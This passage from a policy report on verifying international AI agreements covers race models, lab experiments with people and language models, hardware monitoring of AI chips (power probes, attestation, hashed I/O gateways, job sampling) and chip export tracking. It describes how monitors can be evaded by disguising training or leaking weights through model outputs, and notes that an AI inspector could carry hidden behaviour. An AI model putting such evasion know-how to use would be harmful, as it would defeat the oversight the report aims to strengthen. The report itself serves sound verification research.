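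This should worry a funder more if companies are likely to be in the affected range. In the example, the reversal happens only if trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. With more trust, going first becomes worthwhile before the agreed stop fails. With trust below about 5 percent, no speed of news is enough. But if the hazard of disaster is 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas put the range between about 34 and 42 percent, which is a believable level of trust between rivals.

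Stopping is permanent in this model, whereas a pause under most AI proposals could be reversed. A company that stopped and found its rival still racing could start again, so it would lose less by stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh note that the threat to resume could help companies stop earlier, but could also keep them racing longer than they otherwise would.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the paper as a reason to build tools for checking what AI companies report and whether they have really slowed down (*Import AI 468*). The results on slow news support him, but the results on trust do so less clearly, as he acknowledges by quoting the passage on how transparency can backfire. Where trust is very low, a monitoring tool has to be fast enough to persuade someone to go first, and an improved tool may still be too slow.

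### Progress that rivals cannot see

A rival can hide its progress by not releasing its AI models. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study this in a second game model, published in September, in which companies can slow down, pause and resume as they like. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed g, slower than companies can develop AI when they race. Disaster becomes possible only when the most capable AI gets ahead of safety knowledge. Companies that "pace" keep AI level with safety knowledge.

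No government enforces anything in this model, so each company slows down only if that is more profitable, given what its rival will do. If the hazard of racing is low, companies race. If it is high, they can sustain pacing but not permanent racing. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety progress favours pacing, because companies that keep level with it give up less growth.

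The extended game includes a lag between when a company develops a model and when it releases it. Rivals see only released models. During the lag, a company that had been pacing can secretly race and build a lead. Its rival starts racing when the evidence appears, but by then the lead is permanent. A longer lag allows a bigger lead and makes cheating more attractive.

The table below gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive, as a share of the average time to disaster in a race. The calculation uses the paper's formula and one of its sets of illustrative values (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5), with a constant hazard whenever AI is ahead of safety.

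| Hazard of disaster while racing | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None, pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 5% of the average time to disaster |
| 0.7 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 55% |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

Shortening the lag before companies see each other's progress therefore matters only when the danger is in the middle range. When the danger is low, companies race even if they can see everything, and when it is high, they can pace even if they see little. Near the lower end of the middle range, companies can pace only if they see each other's progress almost immediately, so a small reduction in secrecy is not enough. Even with a short lag, joint racing remains possible, as it does in Gan's game.

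Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outsiders track their internal research, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR, which measures what AI models can do. Unlike the checks on chips and data centres described earlier, an evaluator inside the company can see models that the company has not released.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

When an evaluator reports how capable a company's unreleased models are, the company's rivals also learn how close the race is. This helps companies detect cheating if they have agreed to pace development, but without an agreement they may use the information to decide how much risk to take.

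*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race of this kind, in which each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed. In the model, knowing more about rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

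An example separate from both papers shows how information can help or harm. Two companies race for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. Each can work carefully or cut corners. In a close race, a company that cuts corners beats a careful rival, but if a company that cut corners wins, there is a 40 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A company that is far ahead wins whatever either does.

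If both companies know the race is close, each gets 0.5 on average when both are careful, and a company that alone cuts corners gets 0.6. Both therefore cut corners, and each gets 0.3. If both know that one is far ahead, the leader works carefully because it will win anyway. If neither knows how large the gap is, each acts on its estimate of the chance that the race is close.

| Chance that the race is close | Risk of disaster if the gap is hidden | Risk of disaster if both know the gap |
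|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0% | 13% |
| 4 in 5 | 40% | 32% |

When close races are unusual, both companies are safer not knowing whether theirs is close. Each suspects that cutting corners would be pointless, so both are careful even when the race is in fact close. When close races are common, both cut corners by default, and learning that one company is far ahead lets the leader stop.

Instead of a tool that reveals the gap, the companies could have one that reveals only whether a rival is cutting corners, early enough to respond in kind. If each company intends to be careful as long as the other is, one that cheats gets 0.6 if undetected and 0.3 if caught. A one-in-three chance of detection is enough to keep both careful in a race they know to be close. If the gap is hidden and there is a four-in-five chance that the race is close, a one-in-six chance of detection is enough. The risk of disaster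 then falls to zero, compared with 32 percent when the companies see the gap but cannot check each other's conduct.

This is a reason to research tools that reveal compliance without revealing capability. Some of the methods described earlier reveal both. Counting a rival's chips, for example, shows how much computing power it has as well as whether it has kept to a limit. A signed statement that a set of chips did no training would reveal much less. An embedded evaluator would reveal capability if it published test scores, but much less if it reported only that a company's unreleased models were within the agreed pace.

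*The Manhattan Trap* reaches a similar position from the study of arms control. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms treaties are rare because a check open enough to prove compliance often also exposes military secrets. An ideal check would show only whether a state was complying. How close a real check can come depends on how easily inspectors can tell banned activity from permitted activity, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in a country's economy and armed forces.

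### Superintelligence as a trust problem

Katzke and Futerman treat even a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma because of its dangers, although winner-take-all races look like the worst case for verification. These dangers include war, loss of control, and the power that whoever controlled the system would gain over their own country's institutions as well as its enemies. In the United States, that power could end liberal democracy.

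In their payoff table, read as their text requires, joint restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and stopping alone 0. By the method used at the start of this section, a side should stop if it is more than 1/9, or 11 percent, confident that the other will. With an instrument that catches half of all cheats, it needs only about 6 percent. They claim that imperfect verification would be enough because each side needs less confidence the more joint restraint is worth compared with joint racing.

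But another example in the same paper has a much stricter requirement. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds, because that is the smaller risk. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90 percent confident that China was holding back too.

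Verification could still change the decision. Suppose the United States could resume after detecting a Chinese project and still finish first, with the same 10 percent risk. Restraint would then be safer if detection succeeded at least 56 percent of the time. That is demanding, since verification must find a secret project in time, but it is well short of certainty.

The gap between 11 percent and 90 percent comes from the assumed danger of racing. In the second example, a government that cares only about survival should hold back if its rival is less likely to build than its own project is to end in disaster. If it thinks that war, loss of control and domestic tyranny together make its own project 50 percent likely to end badly, it needs only 50 percent confidence that its rival will hold back. A government that dismisses these dangers will accept almost no verification as good enough. Katzke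 and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument is strongest for governments that already believe a race would be very dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to recognise, because it would need enormous data centres visible to satellites and the rest of the economy would not depend on it until it succeeded. In a footnote they accept that smaller or more widely distributed training runs would be harder to detect. Their premise also weakens if superintelligence comes from automated research on the same chips and models that companies use to serve customers. Satellite images could then locate the data centre but not show what it was doing, so governments would need workload monitoring, which researchers have yet to perfect. Katzke and Futerman nonetheless consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology.

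### Races in the laboratory

These models assume that players weigh risks consistently. Two recent experiments tested how people and language models behave in a simple race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 online participants played in pairs. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

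Players who won or tied the race risked a setback that would make them lose everything they had earned in it. The risk rose with the share of their choices that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The published rules imply that two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent.

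The researchers preregistered two predictions, and the results supported neither. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices. Unsafe choices were frequent in all three groups.

The history of the race predicted behaviour, although the researchers found this in exploratory analysis after their planned tests had failed. For a player who was level in the race and had previously chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90 percent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for an effect of race position was weaker, and in one version of the analysis the separate effect of being ahead was not significant.

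These patterns fit the worry about revealing capability, because every player could see how far ahead or behind they were. The authors attribute the patterns to fear of falling behind, which depends on that knowledge. But the experiment had no comparison group that could not see the gap, so it cannot show whether hiding it would have made players more careful. One player's recklessness also could not ruin the other, so the experiment left out the shared danger that gives rivals a reason to stop together in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

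Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and extended it to groups of up to five players. Before interpreting any choices, they tested the models' understanding of the game with 41 questions on its rules, payoffs and current state. Models that recalled the rules well were sometimes poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Rewording the game or supplying correct arithmetic could change a model's later choices, even though the rules were the same.

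The seven models had no common strategy. Some with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded differently to risk, to their rivals' moves and to being behind. Adding a third, fourth or fifth player did not change behaviour in a consistent direction. The paper describes these results as exploratory and limits them to the models and prompts tested, so they are poor evidence of how governments or companies would behave.

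Neither experiment tests monitoring. Human players saw their rival's last move, accumulated risk and progress in every round, and the language models also saw the disclosed state of the race and everyone's previous moves. No group received this information late, incompletely or with errors. The human study lists monitoring as a topic for future work. To test Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that faster news can first hurt and then help, an experiment would have to compare at least three delays, with players who had some reason to doubt that their rival would ever stop.

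## How verification tools work and how far engineering has got

The game models represent monitoring as a cost, a delay or a chance of catching a cheat. In 2026, researchers began to measure such quantities on real hardware. In one experiment, a probe clamped to the power cable of a single AI chip detected forbidden training about three seconds after it began. Large data centres hold 100,000 such chips or more, and a rival state could put far more effort into defeating the probe than the experimenters did.

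### Signatures from inside the chip

Attestation starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key, which it uses to sign statements, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates confirming that each public key belongs to a genuine chip. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which applies attestation to safety tests of confidential models, explains that the chip then signs a report identifying the software it has loaded, from the lowest-level code up to the application. The report includes a temporary key that lets an outsider confirm that an encrypted connection leads to that software. Each party checks the report itself, without relying on a central service.

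The software runs in an isolated area of the chip called a trusted execution environment, which stops even the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. A company could use one to prove facts about a job without revealing its model or data.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how Microsoft's commercial Azure cloud already runs language models in such an environment and publishes a list of the approved model and software versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced Harack and colleagues' report, says that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can support verification today, at limited scale and for computations that are not very sensitive. It expects verification of highly sensitive computations to take a few years of intense effort.

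Those customers mostly want protection from their cloud provider, which is a less dangerous opponent than a rival state. If a chip's secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, the signatures prove nothing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could protect their keys from a well-resourced government. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, which is a further problem for a government that distrusts its rival's chip-makers.

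The protected mode also did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), while the largest training runs use thousands. That finding comes from an earlier report, which also said that Nvidia had suggested adding the feature in its next generation, so the limit may not apply to the newest chips.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the technology in Aarne and Petrie's treaty model, would move the trusted part to a separate processor. This processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. A tamper-resistant enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tried to break in. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of a report by Scher and Thiergart, who both worked there, adds that such a processor has less to do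 than an AI chip and could be easier to make. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that, once someone took on the work, engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing the data or requiring trust in the chip. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) judges the extra computing prohibitive for commercial use, but IFP thinks prizes could reduce it. ZPrize, an industry-funded competition, paid out more than $4 million for faster proofs and produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category. In one category the gain reached 150 times.

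### Reading a chip from the outside

Training and inference, the running of a finished model, put different loads on a chip. Both process an input, but training also calculates how the model should change, which takes roughly twice as much computation as processing the input, and then updates the model's parameters. The speed of the chip's memory limits the update, so power draw dips briefly while it happens.

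In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for these differences in nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They sampled the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and built a classifier to recognise training. Collecting the readings did not measurably slow the chips, whereas a more detailed Nvidia profiling tool can make a job at least 13 times slower.

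The readings pass through software that the chip's owner controls, so the method works against an owner only if tamper-proof hardware protects the readings. This is less of a problem for a cloud provider monitoring its customers, because customers do not control the host computer.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip, so they did not have to rely on the owner's software. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of workload. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe and chip, but his detector learns only the pattern of the work that the owner has declared. It raises an alarm at anything else, so the verifier doesn't have to predict every kind of forbidden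 work.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine built-in readings, once a second | Current in the power cable | Current in the power cable |
| Hardware | Nine chip types, up to eight chips at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Undisguised work | 98.2% classified correctly | 97% classified correctly | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
| Disguised training of a kind the detector had not seen | 92.2% detected on average, about 43% in the hardest case | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth | At least 99.9% of windows for all five disguises |
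| False alarms | 3.06% of non-training runs | Not comparable | One in 8.8 hours of declared work |

The results of disguise tests can change quickly. An additional rule aimed at the parameter update raised detection of Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest disguise to at least 98 percent. Disguise also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. A cheat who accepts the slowdown needs more chips or more time, and either gives other tools more to detect.

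Kimpson also ran his detector continuously for a day, with 192 short bursts of training hidden among ordinary inference. It caught all 188 bursts that the recording didn't cut off, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. His model was small, with 168 million parameters, and none of the hidden work was tuned specifically to fool his detector. The detector also depends on its initial recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time that the chip was idle, which is an obvious fault. Other faults in the recordings can make the detector miss training without any warning. Testing it on known training revealed one such fault, because the faulty detector flagged only 0.17 percent of that training while a sound one flagged all of it, but this check doesn't catch every fault.

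False alarms become a serious problem in a large data centre. If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor and each monitor gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 270,000 a day. One alarm in 8.8 hours is too little evidence to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks. A practical system would have to combine signals from many chips before alerting anyone. Otherwise, false alarms could cancel the benefit of monitoring, as in the trust model of the previous section.

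Monitoring a whole building might be easier in one respect, because chips that train a model together work in step, so their power draw rises and falls together. With 10,000 chips, the combined swing is 10,000 times that of a single chip, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel and grow only about 100 times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) predicts that this effect will favour a meter on the whole facility, but it tested detection only on synthetic data from a model of data centre power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation that a power record allows. It addresses the amount of computing rather than the kind, which is closer to what a cap on training compute requires.

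Limiting chips' network connections is another way to control their use from outside the chip. Machines training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while sending text answers to users takes little bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping, for example, 128 chips with fast links to one another and only a slow link to everything else. The group could still serve customers, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. Inspectors would have to confirm that no other links exist.

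### A record of everything that leaves the building

A power meter can distinguish training from inference, but it can't show which model ran or what the model was asked to do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording all data entering and leaving a data centre in a form the verifier can check but not read.

The idea relies on hashes. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. A verifier who holds the hash can later confirm that a file is the original. The system would work as follows:

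1. All traffic to and from the data centre passes through a gateway device, which removes places in the network packets where someone could hide messages.
2. The device calculates hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The owner keeps the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to a secure facility.
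5. Computers there repeat the declared work, check that the results match and test whether the work was allowed. The verifier learns the outcome but does not see the data.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. An optical splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the owner can confirm that only hashes are leaving. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a value before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Both sides do have to trust the optical parts, but these are simple enough to inspect. Cankaya and colleagues chose this approach partly because a 2026 survey of chip manufacturing found no single technique that could rule out sabotage by a highly capable state.

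The design aims to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but doesn't directly prevent the work. It assumes that the gateway is the only way out, which guards, cameras and inspections would have to ensure. Some information could still leave within a model's ordinary answers. For a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues put this leak at up to 40 megabits a second, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making AI calculations exactly repeatable would reduce the leak, and they point to DeepSeek's release of software that makes them repeatable for a large commercial model.

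So far the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits a second. A typical data centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, around 2,500 times as much, although the paper cites existing equipment that handles similar tasks at full speed. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour.

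Researchers have tested the re-running step on real models. The same model can give slightly different results on the same question because chips round numbers differently, so a checker can't require an exact match. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) measures how likely the declared model was to produce each piece of an answer and flags the improbable ones. On one open model, with a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, this cut the information that could be smuggled out to less than 0.5 percent of what an unchecked system would allow. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. These tests covered inference, and re-running samples of a large training job would also require a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

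### How many jobs to check

Re-running every job would double the computing bill, so the verifier checks a random sample. Suppose an owner runs n jobs that break the rules, and the verifier checks each job with probability f. The chance that all n escape is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the verifier checks 1 percent of jobs at random and 100 jobs break the rules, the chance that it checks at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

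| Share of jobs checked | 10 violating jobs | 100 violating jobs | 1,000 violating jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | More than 99.9% |

Sampling catches large violations well but often misses small ones. In Gan's baseline, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. If verifiers check 1 percent of jobs, a violation has to involve at least 39 jobs before the chance of detection is that high. The checks have to happen within the response window, so annual audits would add little even with a large sample.

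Cankaya and colleagues rearrange the formula to find how many records to check when a given share of them is false. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. A data centre with a billion records needs the same 3,200 checks as one with ten million, provided that the same share is false.

These figures assume that a check always recognises a violation. If it does so only half the time, the verifier in the first example has a 39 percent chance of catching the owner instead of 63 percent. The figures also assume that every job is in the record. An undeclared job on a chip that the verifier doesn't know about can't be sampled.

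Sampling also requires ongoing computing. If re-running a job takes as much computing as the original, checking 1 percent of the work of 100,000 chips uses about 1,000 chips in the secure facility. A verifier could check a smaller share to save money, but would then be likely to detect only larger violations.

### Counting chips and accounting for their time

Inspectors would count chips on site, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. Portal monitoring, a permanent watch on the gates, would show whether chips enter or leave. MIRI thinks governments could do this almost immediately with existing technology if they agreed to let the inspectors in. The verifier would learn how many chips a rival has and where they are, but not what the chips compute.

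Chips could also report their location by answering signals from several servers, since the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. This would reveal only a general area, without an inspector visiting the site, but the chip's signing key has to be protected from a government that wants to fake the reply. Location checks are also useful for export control, even without a treaty.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because secret sites may be hard to detect and several small sites can increasingly work together on one training run. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could watch the supply from the factory onwards.

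Once the verifier knows how many chips there are, it can check whether their time is accounted for. For example, a site with 10,000 chips supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier confirms how 97 percent of those hours were used, 216,000 remain unexplained. If a forbidden training run needs a million chip-hours, one month's unexplained time is too little, but five months' is enough. The verifier would have to confirm a larger share or watch for training over the whole period. Ten such sites could supply enough unexplained time in a single month if they could work together, so the total across a country matters more than the amount at one site.

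### An inspector that answers yes or no

Rules about what computing is used for are hard to check with a meter. A government might want to know whether a rival has trained a model on forbidden virology data, or whether the rival's researchers have kept to an agreed line of work. A human inspector could find out only by reading the rival's secrets.

IFP describes instead using an AI inspector that both sides trust. It would examine the sensitive material in a secure facility, report only whether the agreement had been broken, and then have its memory wiped. A yes-or-no answer to a question fixed in advance reveals very little, but the answers to a thousand detailed questions could reveal a lot. The two sides would therefore need to limit the questions as well as the form of the answers.

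The AI inspector might also be unreliable. IFP warns that the inspected side could prepare its files to mislead the inspector, and expects a continuing contest between attack and defence. It therefore wants other tools to confirm the AI's findings. Scher and Thiergart say AI inspection needs favourable developments in AI technology. Both sides would also have to examine the inspector, because a system trained by one of them might contain hidden behaviour. IFP considers AI inspectors immature, like the other tools on its list. They depend more than those tools on AI being trustworthy, which is part of what an agreement might exist to ensure.

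### How long the tools would take

The published estimates run from "immediately" to several years, mostly because they refer to different tools and different finishing points.

| Tool | What existed in 2026 | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections and chip counts | Established inspection methods | Almost none (MIRI) |
| Protected computing on existing chips | Commercial product at limited scale | A few years for highly sensitive work (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) |
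| Devices outside the chip | Tests on single chips, designs for networks | Perhaps several months of focused effort (Harack and colleagues) |
| Network gateway | Design and software simulation | A few months for a demonstration device (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Secure processor beside the chip | Design | Under two years for one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
| New mechanisms inside the chip | Designs | Several years (Harack and colleagues) |

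Harack and colleagues think that rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they examined need years of research, but they also think governments could verify many agreements very soon, given enough political will and wide physical access for inspectors. Harack and colleagues assume that states will use AI for secret military and intelligence work and will insist on protecting those secrets, which rules out most of the intrusive access that Scher and Thiergart would rely on in an emergency.

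A demonstration also takes much less time than a working system. Verifiers can use new chip features only after manufacturers redesign the chip, produce it and sell enough to replace a large part of the existing stock. Equipment outside the chip avoids this wait, and factories can make it with older, simpler processes that both sides may be able to watch. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about such equipment mainly for this reason. They estimate that designing, building and deploying a device would take several months, but they are still asking for a roadmap for the secure facility that would check its records.

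New evidence has also appeared since the estimates were made. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that classifying work from power use would probably be difficult against a determined state, but might be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to examples of permitted work. Kimpson's experiment tried something close to that. His results support their guess for a single chip and for disguises that nobody had adapted to his detector, but they do not show that the method would survive an attack by a state.

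Most of the estimates count time from the start of a serious effort, and hardly anyone has started one.

### A small field and a proposal to enlarge it

Barely 50 people work on verification worldwide, so whole families of tools may depend on a few individuals. Two of the three measurements above, those by Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson, depend on one model of chip, the H200, hosted by one company, Amodo.

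IFP proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would decide which claims it wants to verify and by when, give grants, and advise American diplomats on what the technology can support. Philanthropists could set it up without the government, but IFP prefers government involvement because officials can help secure cooperation between competing companies and know what a treaty would need.

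The consortium would also provide hardware for testing. IFP's estimate for an ideal cluster reflects hardware prices. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack can cost more than $3 million. Companies could donate some of the equipment. Researchers need direct access to the hardware because they have to tamper with it and sometimes break it.

Small prizes would go to teams that solve problems with a clear definition of success, such as recognising a workload even when someone has interfered with the readings. A larger contest would give each team a cluster using less than one megawatt and have the teams make mock agreements with one another. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught or for proving that another team had broken one. This would address the main gap in the experiments so far, which is that the same researchers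 usually designed both the detector and the disguises. IFP concedes that no contest can match what a national intelligence service might do.

After that, the consortium would coordinate construction of a pilot data centre where every computation can be verified, to test whether the separate tools work together at a reasonable cost. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, would pay for complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund the underlying science. IFP says the NSF's share would need no new money from Congress, because the agency has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for a programme of independent research organisations. That money is for every field of science, so verification would have to compete for it.

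IFP acknowledges that American involvement could reduce other governments' confidence in the tools, but thinks the speed gained by having the US government lead matters more. Harack and colleagues put more weight on open projects that anyone can examine and use. If a Chinese ministry suspects that an American instrument hides a way to spy, it may insist on redesigning or rebuilding it, which would lose some of the time gained by starting early. Cankaya and colleagues' approach is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't require either side to trust the other's processors.

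IFP also wants intelligence agencies to get better at finding foreign data centres and working out how they are used. It expects governments to rely on this intelligence for much of their verification if they reach a deal before the cooperative tools are ready.

### When better algorithms need fewer chips

These tools check compute, but AI also improves through better algorithms. IFP says that training may be becoming at least ten times more compute-efficient each year. At that rate, a forbidden run that needs a million chip-hours today would need 100,000 next year. The site with 216,000 unexplained chip-hours a month would have too few to complete that run in a month today, but more than twice as many as it needed a year later.

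To hold capability roughly constant, governments would therefore have to lower a compute cap tenfold each year and inspect smaller sites. If only sites with at least 5,000 chips needed inspecting at first, sites with 500 would need it after a year and sites with 50 after two. The number of places to inspect could grow very quickly. The limit might eventually cover powerful gaming chips, and Harack and colleagues note that some of these are almost as capable as specialised AI chips. MIRI says that governments will have to revise what counts as AI compute as algorithms improve.

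Harack and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assume that algorithms may improve rapidly and that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss, and still conclude that verification is possible. Any AI system has to run on hardware, so a scheme that can check what chips compute remains useful even when AI needs less computing. This answer is convincing for chips inside the scheme but weaker for chips outside it, because each algorithmic improvement makes a given number of hidden chips more dangerous.

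Some tools will therefore become outdated faster than others. Counting chip-hours against a fixed limit becomes less informative as training requires less compute. A power probe that detects training of any size doesn't have this problem, but it can't show whether a small training job is permitted. Re-running recorded jobs reveals the most about the work but needs the most new infrastructure.

An agreement could try to slow algorithmic progress by restricting certain kinds of research. Researchers test new algorithms with experiments, which also use compute, but an experiment can be far smaller than a full training run and look like ordinary work. For example, IFP says that a rule allowing reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results, only if it makes them safer "may be impossible to verify in principle".

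Governments would then depend more on people. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be useful for checking a wide range of claims, including those about how a company develops its models. Harack and colleagues say that states could set up personnel checks comparatively quickly, but consider them too unreliable to support an agreement alone. Network gateways also would not record insights that researchers memorise and take out of the building.

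## What verification research yields without a treaty

Nvidia's chip-tracking software covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips by the end of November 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, although no agreement between rivals required it. Governments, AI companies and cloud customers have their own reasons to check where chips are, what runs on them and who can access the results. Whether this demand justifies verification research depends on how much the research would improve on existing products. The case is stronger if a treaty could later use the same tools, because one budget would then pay for both current and treaty uses.

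### Tracking exported chips

The US government bars Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips without a licence, and smugglers send chips through third countries to get around the rule. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes an alleged scheme in which people connected with the server maker Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion of AI servers to a Bangkok company but shipped them to China. To fool compliance officers, the conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to peel serial-number stickers off real Nvidia servers and stuck them on dummies, so an inspector who only counted boxes and read labels could have passed the site.

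Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a location check times a chip's signed reply to a trusted server instead of relying on the label. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Shenzhen is some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip over fibre between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen takes at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply takes five milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion also causes delays. A dummy server can't sign a reply, but a smuggler who extracted a real chip's key could use it to sign replies from a cheap computer near the trusted server.

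Members of both US parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make checks like this compulsory. The Senate text published by US Congress would have required location verification on covered chips within 180 days. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is milder and gives the Commerce Department a year to write the final rule. Companies could comply through location checks, periodic on-site audits, or statements from a reliable firm that controls the chips and has accounted for all of them. The amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches or new hardware.

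Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

Nvidia began developing location verification for its chips before the law required it. In December 2025 it was privately demonstrating optional software that could estimate which country a chip was in (Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*). In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). At the end of that month it extended the requirement to AI cloud companies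 outside the United States more widely, so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips. It also promised physical checks after delivery but disclosed no penalties for refusing (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses a small program on the customer's machine to collect measurements signed by the chip. A remote Nvidia service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The signed check works only on the two newest generations of chips, so it does not cover the older H100, which reporters have found on open sale in a Shenzhen market.

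It is hard to know how much smuggling the software prevents. US officials believe that more than 115,000 restricted chips have already reached China, more than Nvidia had said the software covered. A smuggler has no reason to enrol a stolen chip, so the check helps mainly when a chip that used to respond stops responding and someone investigates. Huizenga's text would let the department demand a report in such cases.

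The US government benefits most. Honest cloud companies could also benefit, because the bill would have officials consider looser export rules for countries whose chips carry the checks. Verification research has contributed little so far, because Nvidia built the software as a management tool using security features it already sold, and the bill would require only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law.

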